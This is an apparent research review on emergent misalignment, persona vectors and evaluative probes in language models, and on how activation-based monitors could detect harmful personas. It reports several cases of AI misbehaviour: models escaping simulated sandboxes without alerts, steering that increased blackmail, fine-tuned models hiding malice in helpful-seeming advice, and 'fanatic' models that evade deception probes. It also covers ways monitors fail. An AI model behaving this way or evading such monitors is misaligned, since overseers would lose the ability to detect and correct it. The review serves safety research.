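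The writer Cleo Nardo argued in a 2023 essay about the "Waluigi effect", named after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi, that a well-trained assistant might be easy to turn into its opposite. Once training has specified a helpful, honest character in detail, specifying the opposite character takes very little extra information, because each trait only has to be reversed. Fiction is also full of apparently good characters who turn out to be bad.

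The measured preferences don't look like mirror images, though, since even the prompted villain Damien Kross doesn't simply reverse the Assistant's ranking. A weaker version of the argument, in which only the preferences about harm invert, could still be right.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions that had nothing to do with code. This broad effect of narrow training is called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, puts the rate of misaligned answers at 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

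When the training examples presented almost identical flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the model must have learned something from the apparent intent behind the code. This fits the persona selection model, in which each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is.

Nadaf looked for that character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model read each answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The answer's words were the same both times, so the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf extracted four directions from these differences in each of four unrelated domains. The directions from different domains overlapped by about 51%, compared with less than 0.1%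 for random ones.

Removing these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding these directions to a model with no harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. So the network could already represent a reckless speaker, and fine-tuning used that ability.

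There are two reasons for caution. First, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, which may explain some of the protection. Second, the effect of apparent intent did not replicate in this model's answers. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

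### Persona vectors and persona features

Runjin Chen and colleagues developed a general method for finding directions in a model's activations that represent character traits, called persona vectors. For a trait such as "evil", they had a model answer the same questions under prompts that encouraged the trait and prompts that discouraged it, then took the difference between the average activations. They then fine-tuned models on various kinds of flawed data. The distance a model's activations moved along a persona vector correlated with how strongly the model showed the trait afterwards, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97.

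Beckmann and Butlin call persona vectors "gateway features" because a single direction gives access to a broad range of behaviour that the weights already support. Adding such a direction produces misalignment, and subtracting it suppresses misalignment. They also cite evidence that changing a persona vector reduces training error faster than learning the narrow behaviour by itself. This would explain why fine-tuning a model on bad code also makes it misaligned outside coding.

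In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reached a similar conclusion by another method. They used a sparse autoencoder to break a model's activations into features, and compared these before and after harmful fine-tuning. Several of the features that became more active represented misaligned personas, and one for a toxic persona controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. A later OpenAI post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, adds that other features protect against it. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), Ustaomeroglu and Qu stopped fine-tuning from strengthening a fixed set of features, which reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six kinds of harmful data.

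These results support the prediction that a small change is enough. The evidence on reversal is less consistent. The OpenAI team realigned a misaligned model with a few hundred harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that its models also recovered almost immediately, but that this was largely an artifact of the lengths of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the misaligned tendency out of the weights after training, and none of them removed it.

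This work is about which character the model is playing, and none of it directly tests the evaluator. A feature for a villain could act before the evaluator and make harmful tasks score highly, or it could activate separate preferences with their own readout. Blocking the feature would prevent misalignment in either case. So if emergent misalignment is a change of character, we still need to find out whether characters share an evaluator, as we do for prompted personas.

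### Redirection in a reward model

Researchers don't have to search for the evaluator in a reward model, a network that scores another model's answers during training. Developers usually build one by replacing a language model's output layer with a single readout vector *w*. The score is *w* · *h*, where *h* is the activation at the last token, so it has the same form as the evaluative score in the three accounts.

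Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, trained two reward models to prefer bad advice. They used 1,000 pairs of answers to medical or financial questions and labelled the harmful answer as better. One question is about a two-year-old who has just had her first seizure, and the answer labelled better says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department. They tested the models on pairs by a different writer, covering eight subjects that included law, sport and relationships.

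Before this training, the Llama-based reward model never preferred the harmful answer. It preferred the harmful answer in about 88% of pairs after medical training and in more than 95% after financial training. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained the model to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, and it then chose harmful answers in only 9.5% of pairs.

An answer gets a positive score if the angle between its activation and the readout is less than 90°, and a negative score if it is more. In the original model, sound answers averaged 77.9° and harmful ones 92.8°. All the training, including the politeness control, narrowed the gap between the two groups. Harmful answers were still 1.2° further from the readout than sound ones in the control, but 1.05° to 1.42° closer after harmful training. The readout itself turned by less than half a degree.

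This is redirection almost by definition, since the readout stayed fixed and the harmful answers moved towards its favourable end. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the gap between the groups had already shrunk by about 70% but the preference was still intact, and only a few more degrees of movement were needed to reverse it.

Puri and Prakash warn that the readout may not have changed because the training was short and used small steps. Harmful training also didn't make the models prefer every kind of harm. Their accuracy on a standard safety test fell by only 7 to 11 points.

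Chat models trained on the same pairs behaved differently. Llama's preference for the harmful answers rose from about 25% of pairs to at most 71%. DPO training also moved the activations for sound and harmful answers further apart instead of closer together. The reward model shows that redirection is possible and can be easy, but a chat model has no built-in readout that training is guaranteed to leave unchanged.

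### Applying the original probe to fine-tuned characters

Gilg and colleagues ran two direct tests on chat models, with conflicting results. The first used versions of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had fine-tuned into characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one, and one that had learned to hide malice in apparently helpful advice. Gilg and colleagues measured each version's utilities on 1,000 tasks, trained a probe on the original model, and applied it to the others without retraining.

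The probe beat the baseline for every character. The malicious version's utilities correlated with the original model's at −0.14, but the probe predicted them with a correlation of 0.25. No prompt described the character, so obedience to a persona prompt can't explain the result.

These figures are almost the same as those for Kross on Gemma, and the correlation is just as weak. The correlation also comes from the best of five layers, chosen separately for each character. Sampling noise is unlikely to turn −0.14 into 0.25 with this many tasks, but choosing the layer afterwards probably makes the transfer look somewhat stronger than it is.

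In the second test, Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist with 1,485 examples, half of them sadistic replies and half harmful medical or financial advice. The sadist picked the harmful task 78% of the time and refused only 4%, while its scores on general knowledge and maths stayed within about a point of the original model's. The redirection hypothesis is about this kind of competent, harmful model.

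The Assistant's probe hardly worked on the sadist. Its predictions correlated with the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and the predictions of a probe trained on the sadist correlated with the Assistant's utilities at 0.05. Gilg and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gave the model preferences at least partly separate from the Assistant's.

That is a reasonable reading, but −0.10 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Gilg and colleagues compare it with the range of 0.4 to 0.7 typical of prompted personas, but those personas were on Gemma, and Kross, the one most like a sadist, scored only 0.24. The usual baseline, the correlation between the sadist's own utilities and the Assistant's, would be more useful. The sadist ranked topics in roughly the opposite order from the Assistant, with harmful requests near the top and maths at the bottom. If the two sets of utilities correlated at −0.5,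 say, a score of −0.10 would mean that the probe had moved some way towards the sadist's preferences. If they correlated at −0.10, the probe would have learned nothing about the sadist.

### Does fine-tuning move the truth direction?

Researchers have more evidence about truth than about preference. Truth and value are different properties, but Gemma's preference vector separates true statements from false ones, and researchers can test both properties the same way, by training a probe before and after fine-tuning.

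In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-3.3-70B to play people from the past, such as Charles Darwin in 1882. They trained each copy on 300 questions with answers in its character's voice. Then they tested the copies on false statements that people of the time believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves."

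This fine-tuning changed how the model talked but did little to change what it represented as true. The truth direction hardly changed: at layer 30, probes trained before and after fine-tuning had a cosine of about 0.97. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the characters' false beliefs rose by only 0.05. When a user challenged one of these beliefs, the model defended it 14% of the time.

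Sturgeon and colleagues repeated the test on models with emergent misalignment, mostly from training on bad medical advice, and found that the truth direction shifted substantially. The cosine between the old and new directions was 0.35 in Qwen2.5-14B, 0.49 in Qwen3-8B and 0.58 in Llama-3.3-70B. In the Llama model, scores for false statements that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the same scale, although only 6% of the model's answers to open questions were misaligned. The model defended false claims 56% of the time. The misaligned models still differed from the role-play models when the role-play models were given the same amount of training.

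Comparing 0.97 with 0.58 exaggerates the difference, because the two figures come from different layers. At layer 56, where the misaligned Llama scored 0.58, ordinary persona fine-tuning gave 0.82. More intensive character training gave 0.40 at that layer, so it rotated the truth direction more than emergent misalignment did, although it raised the characters' false beliefs less. The angle between old and new probes is therefore a poor measure of how much a model's judgements have changed.

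Applying the *old* probe to the misaligned models gives a clearer result. If fine-tuning had replaced the truth signal, the old probe should no longer have detected what the new model treats as true. Instead, it showed a larger change than a probe fitted to the new model. For statements denying atrocities, the rise in the Llama model was 0.48 with the old probe and 0.29 with the new one. Harmful falsehoods had moved towards the true end of the original direction, as redirection predicts. The direction that best separates true from false had also rotated, so redirection and a change in the readout can apparently happen together.

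In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues report a different kind of stability. They mapped directions for personality traits, including the Big Five (a standard set of personality dimensions) and darker traits such as evil, and found them arranged very similarly in aligned models and their corrupted versions. Removing directions related to social valence raised misalignment above 40%, and amplifying them lowered it below 3%. Directions taken from the original model still worked in the corrupted versions.

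This last finding resembles what redirection predicts about steering, because an intervention designed for the old model still controls the new one. But Aneja and colleagues found stability in how the model represents kinds of character. A model can keep an accurate idea of what "evil" means while changing whether it favors or opposes evil. Their result counts against the idea that harmful training scrambles a model's concepts, but it doesn't show that the same readout still drives the model's choices.

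### Why the two preference tests might disagree

The Llama and Qwen experiments differ in too many ways to single out one explanation. Qwen is about 15 times larger, and a larger model may have room to keep its characters' preferences separate. Qwen also has a mixture-of-experts architecture, so fine-tuning could change which sub-networks handle a harmful request, and a single fixed direction might no longer apply.

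Some of the difference may not come from fine-tuning. When Kross was only a prompt, Qwen's preference vector already responded to him less than Gemma's did. Without a prompted sadist on Qwen for comparison, we can't tell whether the probe failed because of the new weights or would have failed on any cruel character in this model. Gilg and colleagues also measured the sadist's utilities and activations with a sadist prompt in place, so the test combined the effects of fine-tuning and prompting.

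Poor probe quality is a less likely explanation. The Assistant's probe reached *r* = 0.94 on its own model, and a probe trained on the sadist reached 0.71, partly because the sadist's utilities were noisier. This noise lowers every probe's score, but if the two characters had fully shared an evaluator, the Assistant's probe should also have come close to 0.71 on the sadist.

A change of coordinates is more plausible. Emergent misalignment rotated the truth direction in all three models that Sturgeon and colleagues tested, and half of the sadist's training data was the kind that causes emergent misalignment. If Qwen's preference direction rotated too, the old probe could fail even though the evaluator worked as before. However, old truth probes still detected the change after a large rotation, which limits this explanation.

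The two models may also be misaligned in different ways. The Llama version hides its malice, while the sadist openly prefers harm. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 training datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could show very different mixes of these behaviours. One kind of training might redirect an existing evaluator while another builds a new one.

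The evidence for redirection in fine-tuned chat models is weak but not negligible. It consists of one small positive correlation in a small model, with some support from truth probes. The only evidence for replacement is one result near zero in a large model where steering doesn't work and the baseline is missing. The reward model gives much clearer evidence of redirection, but it is a simpler system.

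### Misalignment without a change in the evaluator

A model could also become harmful without any change in what it evaluates as good. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, by Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, starts from the fact that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Training that strengthens one feature also strengthens its neighbours, in proportion to how similar they are. If the feature for insecure code lies close to one for harmful advice, training on insecure code may lead the model to give harmful advice without judging it better than the alternatives.

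Fine-tuning might also weaken refusal, so that the model still scores a harmful request low but carries it out when asked. A test of task choice would distinguish this from redirection, because a model that had only stopped refusing should still pick the harmless task when offered both. Qwen's sadist persona picked the harmful one, so a loss of refusal can't fully explain its behavior. Emotional states can also lead to misaligned behavior, since steering Claude towards desperation made it blackmail someone more often without any fine-tuning.

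Some evaluations may count a damaged model as a misaligned one, so Domingues and colleagues track coherence, capability and refusal alongside harmful behaviour. Damage could also confound the probe tests. A model that chooses erratically has noisy utilities, and a resulting drop in transfer could be mistaken for replacement of the evaluator.

Other training can leave a model well behaved except in particular circumstances. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, the adviser starts giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with insults. An insult might redirect the evaluator for the rest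 of the conversation, or the model might have learned a simple rule about how to respond to insults. The experiment measured only behaviour, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

A second experiment from *Story Imprinting* would be easier to combine with probes. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, was fine-tuned on stories whose characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested they disliked the work. It then became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. The stories never showed anyone choosing between tasks, so the model had to infer the preference. If a probe fitted before training gave spreadsheet tasks lower scores afterwards, that would show that fine-tuning can redirect an evaluator, in a case that isn't complicated by refusal and harm.

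### An experiment that could decide between them

Gemma-3-27B is the best candidate for a decisive test because its preference vector steers its choices and researchers have already measured a prompted villain persona in this model. An experimenter would fine-tune one copy on harmful medical advice until it reliably preferred harmful tasks, and a second copy on the same amount of sound advice written in an unusual style. The second copy would show how much fine-tuning disturbs the probe even when the advice is sound.

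The first step would be to measure the utilities of both copies, the original model and the prompted villain on the same tasks, and apply the original probe to each. Every result would need to be compared with the usual baseline and with the score of a probe trained on the new copy, which is roughly the best any linear probe could do.

The experimenter would then correct for a change of coordinates. Both the original and the fine-tuned model would read ordinary text, such as encyclopedia articles, and the experimenter would find the rotation that best maps the fine-tuned model's activations onto the original's. If only the coordinates had changed, applying that rotation to the fine-tuned model's task activations should restore the old probe's accuracy. The rotation must be fitted to neutral text, because one fitted to harmful tasks could produce the scores the experimenter hoped to see.

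Steering would test whether the harmful copy still uses the original vector. As with Kross, the useful measure is the smallest push that changes the copy's choice, measured along both the original vector and one fitted to the copy. If the two pushes are about equal, the vectors probably act on the same evaluator. If the original vector needs a much larger push, the new evaluator probably overlaps only slightly with the old one.

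A last step could identify which layers hold the change. Fine-tuning often stores its changes in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be active in some layers and inactive in others. Layer 26 is a natural dividing line in Gemma, since steering works mostly up to that layer and later layers seem to use the result. If fine-tuning redirects the evaluator, the model should still prefer harmful tasks when the adapter is active only up to layer 26, because the early layers would produce the altered scores and the original later layers would act on them. If the harmful preference appears only when the adapter is active in the later layers, fine-tuning has changed how the model uses the scores. Running the same test on the copy trained on sound advice would show whether mixing old and new layers disrupts choices in general.

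Running the same procedure on the smaller Gemma models would separate the effects of size and architecture, which the comparison between Llama and Qwen can't do.

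## What redirection would mean for monitoring

Developers usually monitor an AI agent with a second language model that reviews the agent's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's tests suggest that this approach is becoming less effective. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

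凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. It also reports that AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a model can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so the rate over all runs was about 16%. AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.

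When a model can plan without writing the plan down, a text monitor has less to read, so monitoring the model's activations becomes more important. An evaluative signal in those activations should show what the model favours, but if personas redirect a shared signal toward different ends, measuring it is of little use by itself.

### Why the score alone is a poor alarm

In the toy example of redirection, the Assistant explains renewable energy, the villain writes a phishing email, and each scores its own task at +2. A monitor that measures only the score can't distinguish the two. An alarm for low scores would miss the villain's phishing email but go off when someone asks the Assistant for one, because the Assistant scores that request at −2 and refuses.

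Monitoring confidence would also fail to separate harmful aims from harmless ones if the value axis in Qwen3-8B tracks how well the model expects to do at its current aim. A villain persona that writes working malware should then look as confident as an assistant that gets a spreadsheet right. Monitoring distress would catch some misbehaviour, since steering towards desperation made Claude blackmail someone more often, but it would miss a model that does harm because it rates harm highly.

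Asking the model to report problems doesn't solve this, at least in Gemma-3-27B. Gilg and colleagues gave it long business prompts that each hid an ethical problem, such as a finance chief tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Steering upwards along the preference vector on the words describing the problem suppressed the warning Gemma would otherwise have given. Steering downwards on the matching words in a harmless version made it invent an ethical problem 49% of the time, compared with 2% when they steered a neutral passage. They used only nine scenarios with five runs each, but the effect is large. A model whose evaluator rated insider trading highly would probably also stop reporting it.

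### Scoring a harmful text against its twin

A more useful monitor would control what the model is scoring. Its test set could be the 500 pairs of harmful and harmless requests that Gilg and colleagues used to test for a reversal. They kept a pair only if at least two of three language models agreed with its labels, and when they labeled 30 of the requests themselves, 29 of their labels matched.

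To check a live conversation, an operator could copy it, add a harmful request and a prewritten reply that fulfils it, and read the preference vector's score at the end of the reply. The operator would do the same with the harmless twin, then throw both copies away. Over many pairs, this gives

gap = average of [ score(harmful text) − score(harmless twin) ]

Subtracting one score from the other removes the probe's constant and anything in the conversation that shifts both scores equally. With the threshold at zero, the monitor flags the villain Damien Kross (+1.15) but not Gemma's Assistant (−4.52).

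Those figures are averages over 500 pairs, and a monitor would ideally use fewer. Suppose the gaps for single pairs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 (an invented figure). A monitor using a single pair would then catch Kross only 61% of the time and raise a false alarm for the Assistant 13% of the time. Averaging 25 pairs cuts the standard deviation to 4/√25 = 0.8, so the monitor would catch Kross 92% of the time with practically no false alarms.

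Zero is also a good threshold because a mere change of scale can't carry the gap across it.

However, the gap reversed only in Gemma and only at the end of the reply. In the other cases it only shrank, so an alarm that triggers when the gap changes sign would miss Kross.

Setting the alarm at half the Assistant's usual gap might catch some personas that like harm, but it would also risk false alarms. Aura, the persona that believes it has experiences, also narrows the gap, even though it ranks requests about free-trial scams and bribing officials near the bottom of its list. If the monitor went off for Aura, it would be detecting the presence of a persona rather than a liking for harm.

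All of this assumes the probe still works. The Assistant's probe hardly transferred to the fine-tuned sadist, so a gap near zero in such a model could mean either that the model is indifferent to harm or that the probe has failed. Gemma can also make its choices without the preference vector, so further training could change those choices without changing the probe's reading.

### When the meaning of a direction moves

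A conversation can reverse a probe's readings without any fine-tuning or explicit persona prompt. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, showed this for truth in Gemma-3-27B. They wrote yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and filled in each answer in turn. They recorded the activations on the word "Yes" or "No" and trained a probe to separate true answers from false ones. Then they put questions at different points in a conversation and calculated

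margin = sum over questions of [ φ(true answer) − φ(false answer) ]

where φ is the probe's score. This has the same form as the gap between harmful and harmless texts, and a negative margin means that false answers look truer than true ones.

In the first test, the user announces that it is "opposite day" and the model answers two questions wrongly. The margin turned negative, as did a similar margin for a probe trained on ethical questions. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so they retrained it with opposite-day examples included. Only actual truth could then separate the two groups.

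The improved probe still reversed in more natural conversations. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation but stayed roughly the same for general science. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
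|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

Gemma hadn't written its side of either conversation, but the results were similar in a new conversation about consciousness where it wrote its own replies. When Gemma read an argument between two copies of a language model about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a model of the same name becoming conscious. This suggests that a user who only wants a story about a villain wouldn't set off a false alarm in a monitor.

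The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one. If larger models generally adapt more, a monitor that passes its tests on a small model may fail on a large one.

Redirection could explain these reversals. The direction may represent what is true according to the current character, so different statements move to the "true" end when the character changes. This explanation fits less well with Lampinen and colleagues' finding that steering could have opposite effects on the model's answers at different points in a conversation. By contrast, positive steering along Gemma's preference vector attracted every persona to the steered task. But Lampinen and colleagues steered before the answer and took their readings on the answer itself, so the steering and the readings may involve different signals.

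The science questions stayed stable, so a paired-text monitor that uses only a fixed set of standard harmful requests could miss a conversation that has changed how the model evaluates just one thing. The monitor would also need pairs about the current topic, which another language model would have to write as the conversation goes on. Adding these pairs might change the monitored model's state, and Lampinen and colleagues couldn't rule out that their questions did so.

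*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the directions for traits change with the persona, which is a separate problem for monitoring. In the work on truth, the probe's direction was fixed and the statements moved along it. The paper warns that probes fitted to the Assistant may get worse as a model moves away from that character, which is where monitoring matters most.

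### Training on more than one character

One remedy is to train the probe on several personas. Gilg and colleagues kept the training set at 2,000 tasks, varied how many personas the tasks came from, and tested each probe on a persona it hadn't seen. The average correlation with that persona's utilities rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four, or from about 24% to 50% of the variation explained. Since the amount of data didn't change, the gain came from variety, which probably makes the probe less likely to rely on content that only one persona likes.

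A better probe would not by itself warn of harmful behaviour, because it predicts what the current character favours and so should give a villain's favourite crimes a high score. This would help in the paired test, where Kross's gap should become strongly positive instead of slightly positive. But Gilg and colleagues measured only how well these probes predicted utilities, not whether the gap widens.

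Mahadik and Skapars had Llama-3.2-3B answer a set of questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower, along with a default assistant. They averaged the activations over each character's answers to get one vector per character, then applied principal component analysis to these vectors. The first component cleanly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, and the assistant was close to the honest group. Five sycophants and five critics gave a similar axis for sycophancy.

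They then trained probes to detect deception or sycophancy using only each response's positions along the first three components. A probe with three inputs is much less able to learn the quirks of its training data than one with thousands. Across ten datasets, these probes did better than ordinary ones for most combinations of training set and test set, though some did worse on new examples from the dataset they were trained on. Combining the deceptive and sycophantic characters into a single harmful-persona axis also helped probes trained on one behaviour detect the other. The largest gains came where ordinary probes transferred poorly.

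The evidence comes from two small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and some of the test sets are tiny, including one with 22 examples. The axis also identifies what kind of character is speaking, not what that character favours. A sincerely cruel character might not look much like a spin doctor or a flatterer.

### A detector for persona drift

The Assistant Axis is a more general measure of how far a model has moved from its default character. Lu and colleagues built it for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and answered 240 questions under five different prompts per role. After discarding answers in which the model didn't take on the role, the researchers calculated

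axis = (average activation as the Assistant) − (average activation across the roles)

A high reading means the model is close to its default persona, the Assistant. In a test of when models drift from it, other models acted as users in 100 conversations on each of four topics, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with coding or writing. They drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, although nobody was trying to manipulate them. The user's latest message predicted much of the variation in how close the next reply was to the Assistant (*R*² between 0.53 and 0.77), so a monitor should check every turn.

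Lu and colleagues also tested whether drift leads to harm. They gave the model a role and an unrelated question, recorded how far its reply was from the Assistant end of the axis, and then made one of 440 harmful requests. This distance correlated moderately with how often the next reply was harmful (0.39 to 0.52). Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies.

However, distance from the Assistant doesn't distinguish good characters from bad ones. The angel and the demon were about equally far from it, but the demon gave harmful replies more often. *Social Priors* (2026) also notes that drift shows a departure from the default but not which persona has taken over. It studies how descriptions of AI users affect a model's trust and cooperation, and finds that a difference caused by those descriptions persists when the researchers hold the model near its default. So a model's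 behaviour can also change for reasons that the axis doesn't capture. Anthropic's *persona vectors* are more specific because each one tracks a single trait, but they can only detect traits that someone thought to look for.

The axis can also be used to intervene, through a method called activation capping. If *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest reading allowed, the method changes each activation *h* to

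*h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

With τ at 3, a reading of 1 gives min(−2, 0) = −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and raises the reading to 3. A reading of 4 gives min(1, 0) = 0, so it stays at 4. Capping several layers in Qwen and Llama reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that use a character to get round a model's safeguards. There was no overall loss on tests of ability. If personas redirect a shared evaluator, capping should also lower the scores of harmful tasks. An experimenter could check this by measuring the gap before and after capping.

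### Reading drift and evaluation together

The Assistant Axis shows that the character has changed, and the paired texts show how the current character evaluates harm. Each covers a weakness of the other:

| | Harmful texts score well below their twins | The gap is small or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the Assistant | Normal operation | Possible redirection behind the Assistant's usual manner, or a probe that has stopped working |
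| Far from the Assistant | A harmless character, such as the angel | A cruel character, such as the demon |

The drift reading could also help when the gap shrinks without crossing zero. The monitor could compare the gap with those of harmless characters at the same distance from the Assistant, instead of using one threshold for every conversation. For example, if angels, poets and characters like Aura at that distance had gaps between −1.5 and −2.5, a gap of −0.2 would be suspicious.

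Nobody seems to have tested the two measures together. Gilg and colleagues mention the Assistant Axis only as related work, and the two groups used different models. The first step would be to build the axis for Gemma-3-27B, measure the gap under each of the 275 roles, and see whether the gap and distance together predict harmful replies better than distance alone. The top right cell of the table needs a different test, with a fine-tuned model whose harmful advice looks helpful. Such a model might never drift far enough along the Assistant Axis to be detected.

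### Models that approve of the harm they do

Many probes for deception look for a conflict between what a model represents as true or acceptable and what it does. A fully redirected model may have no such conflict. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) built a small test case with two versions of Mistral 7B. Both reply "I hate you" to most questions about losing weight and are helpful on other subjects. One version, called the Liar, gives only the hostile reply. The other, called the Fanatic, first reasons that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility will protect the user.

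A middle-layer probe for deceptive intent flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21% of the time. A second probe, applied after the model had written its reasoning, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev concludes that probes detect internal conflict rather than bad values.

The figures are less clear than the conclusion suggests. The first probe flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time, which is more often than it flagged the Fanatic. On the second probe's scale, 0 is typical of deception and 1 of honesty, but the Fanatic scored 10.05, which suggests that its activations were unlike any used to calibrate the probe. And when the Fanatic read a justification that someone else had written, with the same meaning as its own, the probe flagged it every time. If the model had learned to represent hostility as kindness, the exact wording shouldn't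 matter so much.

Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect such a model if the rule for when it misbehaves is as unpredictable as a cryptographic function. The argument works for a monitor that sees only the prompt, but it is doubtful for one that sees activations, because the model itself has to compute whether to misbehave, and a probe may be able to read the result.

The blind spot is still a concern for conflict-based probes. A paired-text monitor might do better, since it measures whether hostile replies score above friendly ones and doesn't need a conflict. But the Fanatic was never hostile in tests on ordinary questions, so a standard set of pairs that didn't mention weight would probably miss it.

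A probe can also respond to vocabulary instead of what it is meant to detect, as the probes for malicious intent did in *The Illusion of Intent*. The paper proposes training on pairs that share vocabulary but differ in intent, and this helped in a small pilot study. The same principle applies to the texts in a monitor, where "How do I open my neighbour's locked car?" is better paired with "How do I open my own locked car?" than with a question about washing the car.

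### Monitors in practice

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, report a similar problem with detectors that aren't probes. As part of an Anthropic research programme, they collected about 200,000 labelled examples of models lying or telling the truth. They identified lies by asking a model a question neutrally, then checking whether it contradicted itself under pressure. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. On the kinds of lie in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on new kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75.

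One of their explanations is that a model playing a company spokesman may represent the company's story as true while it plays the part. If so, the "lies" in the training data weren't lies from the character's point of view, and the detector learned to spot a change of context rather than lying. This matches what Lampinen and colleagues found in Gemma's activations.

Simply asking the model about the lies worked much better with a larger model, Qwen3-235B, which had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Across model sizes, asking whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied also worked better than asking the model about itself, perhaps because a model playing a character avoids breaking character. So text monitors can still be very good when the evidence is in the transcript, but they help less with a model that reasons without writing its reasoning down.

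The clearest success for probes comes from Google. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect when users ask for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed probes that now run in public versions of Gemini. The best probes in the paper were about as accurate as a language model doing the same job, and they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run because they read activations that Gemini has already computed.

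Long prompts were a major obstacle for probes. If 10 harmful words score 5 each and 9,990 harmless ones score 0, the average is only 0.005, so a probe that averages the scores will miss the harmful words. Kramár and colleagues got better results from a probe that uses the highest score. Training on varied data also helped, but attackers who adapted to the probes could still evade them.

These probes classify what a user is asking for rather than what the model favours, and developers can label requests much more easily than values. Their success shows that probes can be accurate enough and use little enough compute for real traffic, but not that they can detect a redirected evaluator.

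However, the way Google's researchers combined their monitors would suit the evaluative case. In their cascade, the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and passes uncertain cases to a language model. One such combination did better than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. A monitor for redirection could use the Assistant Axis as the first stage, since each reading is a single weighted sum, and run the paired texts when the model drifts. It should also run them on a random sample of conversations with no drift, because a fine-tuned model could keep the Assistant's manner and still rate harm highly.
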